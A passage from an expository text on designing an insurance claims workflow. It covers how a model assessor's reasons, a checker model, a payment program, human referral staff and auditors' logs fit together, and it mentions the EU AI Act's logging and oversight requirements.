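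Both forms are useful between the assessor and the checker. The checker can compare the reasons with the policy wording, and a validator can test the amount. If the reasons don't support the decision, the checker can send the claim back, which uses a model call instead of 20 minutes of an employee's time.

The payer needs a record because it is an ordinary program and can't reverse a transfer. A sentence from a template lets staff read the order without creating a second instruction. A person acts on referrals, however, and there are only 15 a day, so an employee can read each one in full. The assessor should therefore be free to explain that the photograph seems fourteen months too old. The category is for counting, and if it conflicts with the explanation, the employee should go by the explanation.

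Auditors may need more than the people who act on the messages, because they use the records to find figures such as last year's total for roofs and the reasons to look into complaints. The EU's AI Act has separate articles on automatic logging and on human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Anyone who runs a system under rules of that kind has to provide both a log that software can search and output that an overseer can understand. The insurer can link the log to the output by putting the claim number on every paragraph, record and generated sentence in a claim, and by storing the template's version with each sentence it produced.

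Restricted English suits the payer's rules better than it suits the messages. The insurer might have a dozen such rules and change them twice a year, so its staff would have time to word each one carefully and check how the software interprets it. An outside auditor could then read the rule that the payer sends no second payment for a claim, and a program could test every payment order against the same sentence.
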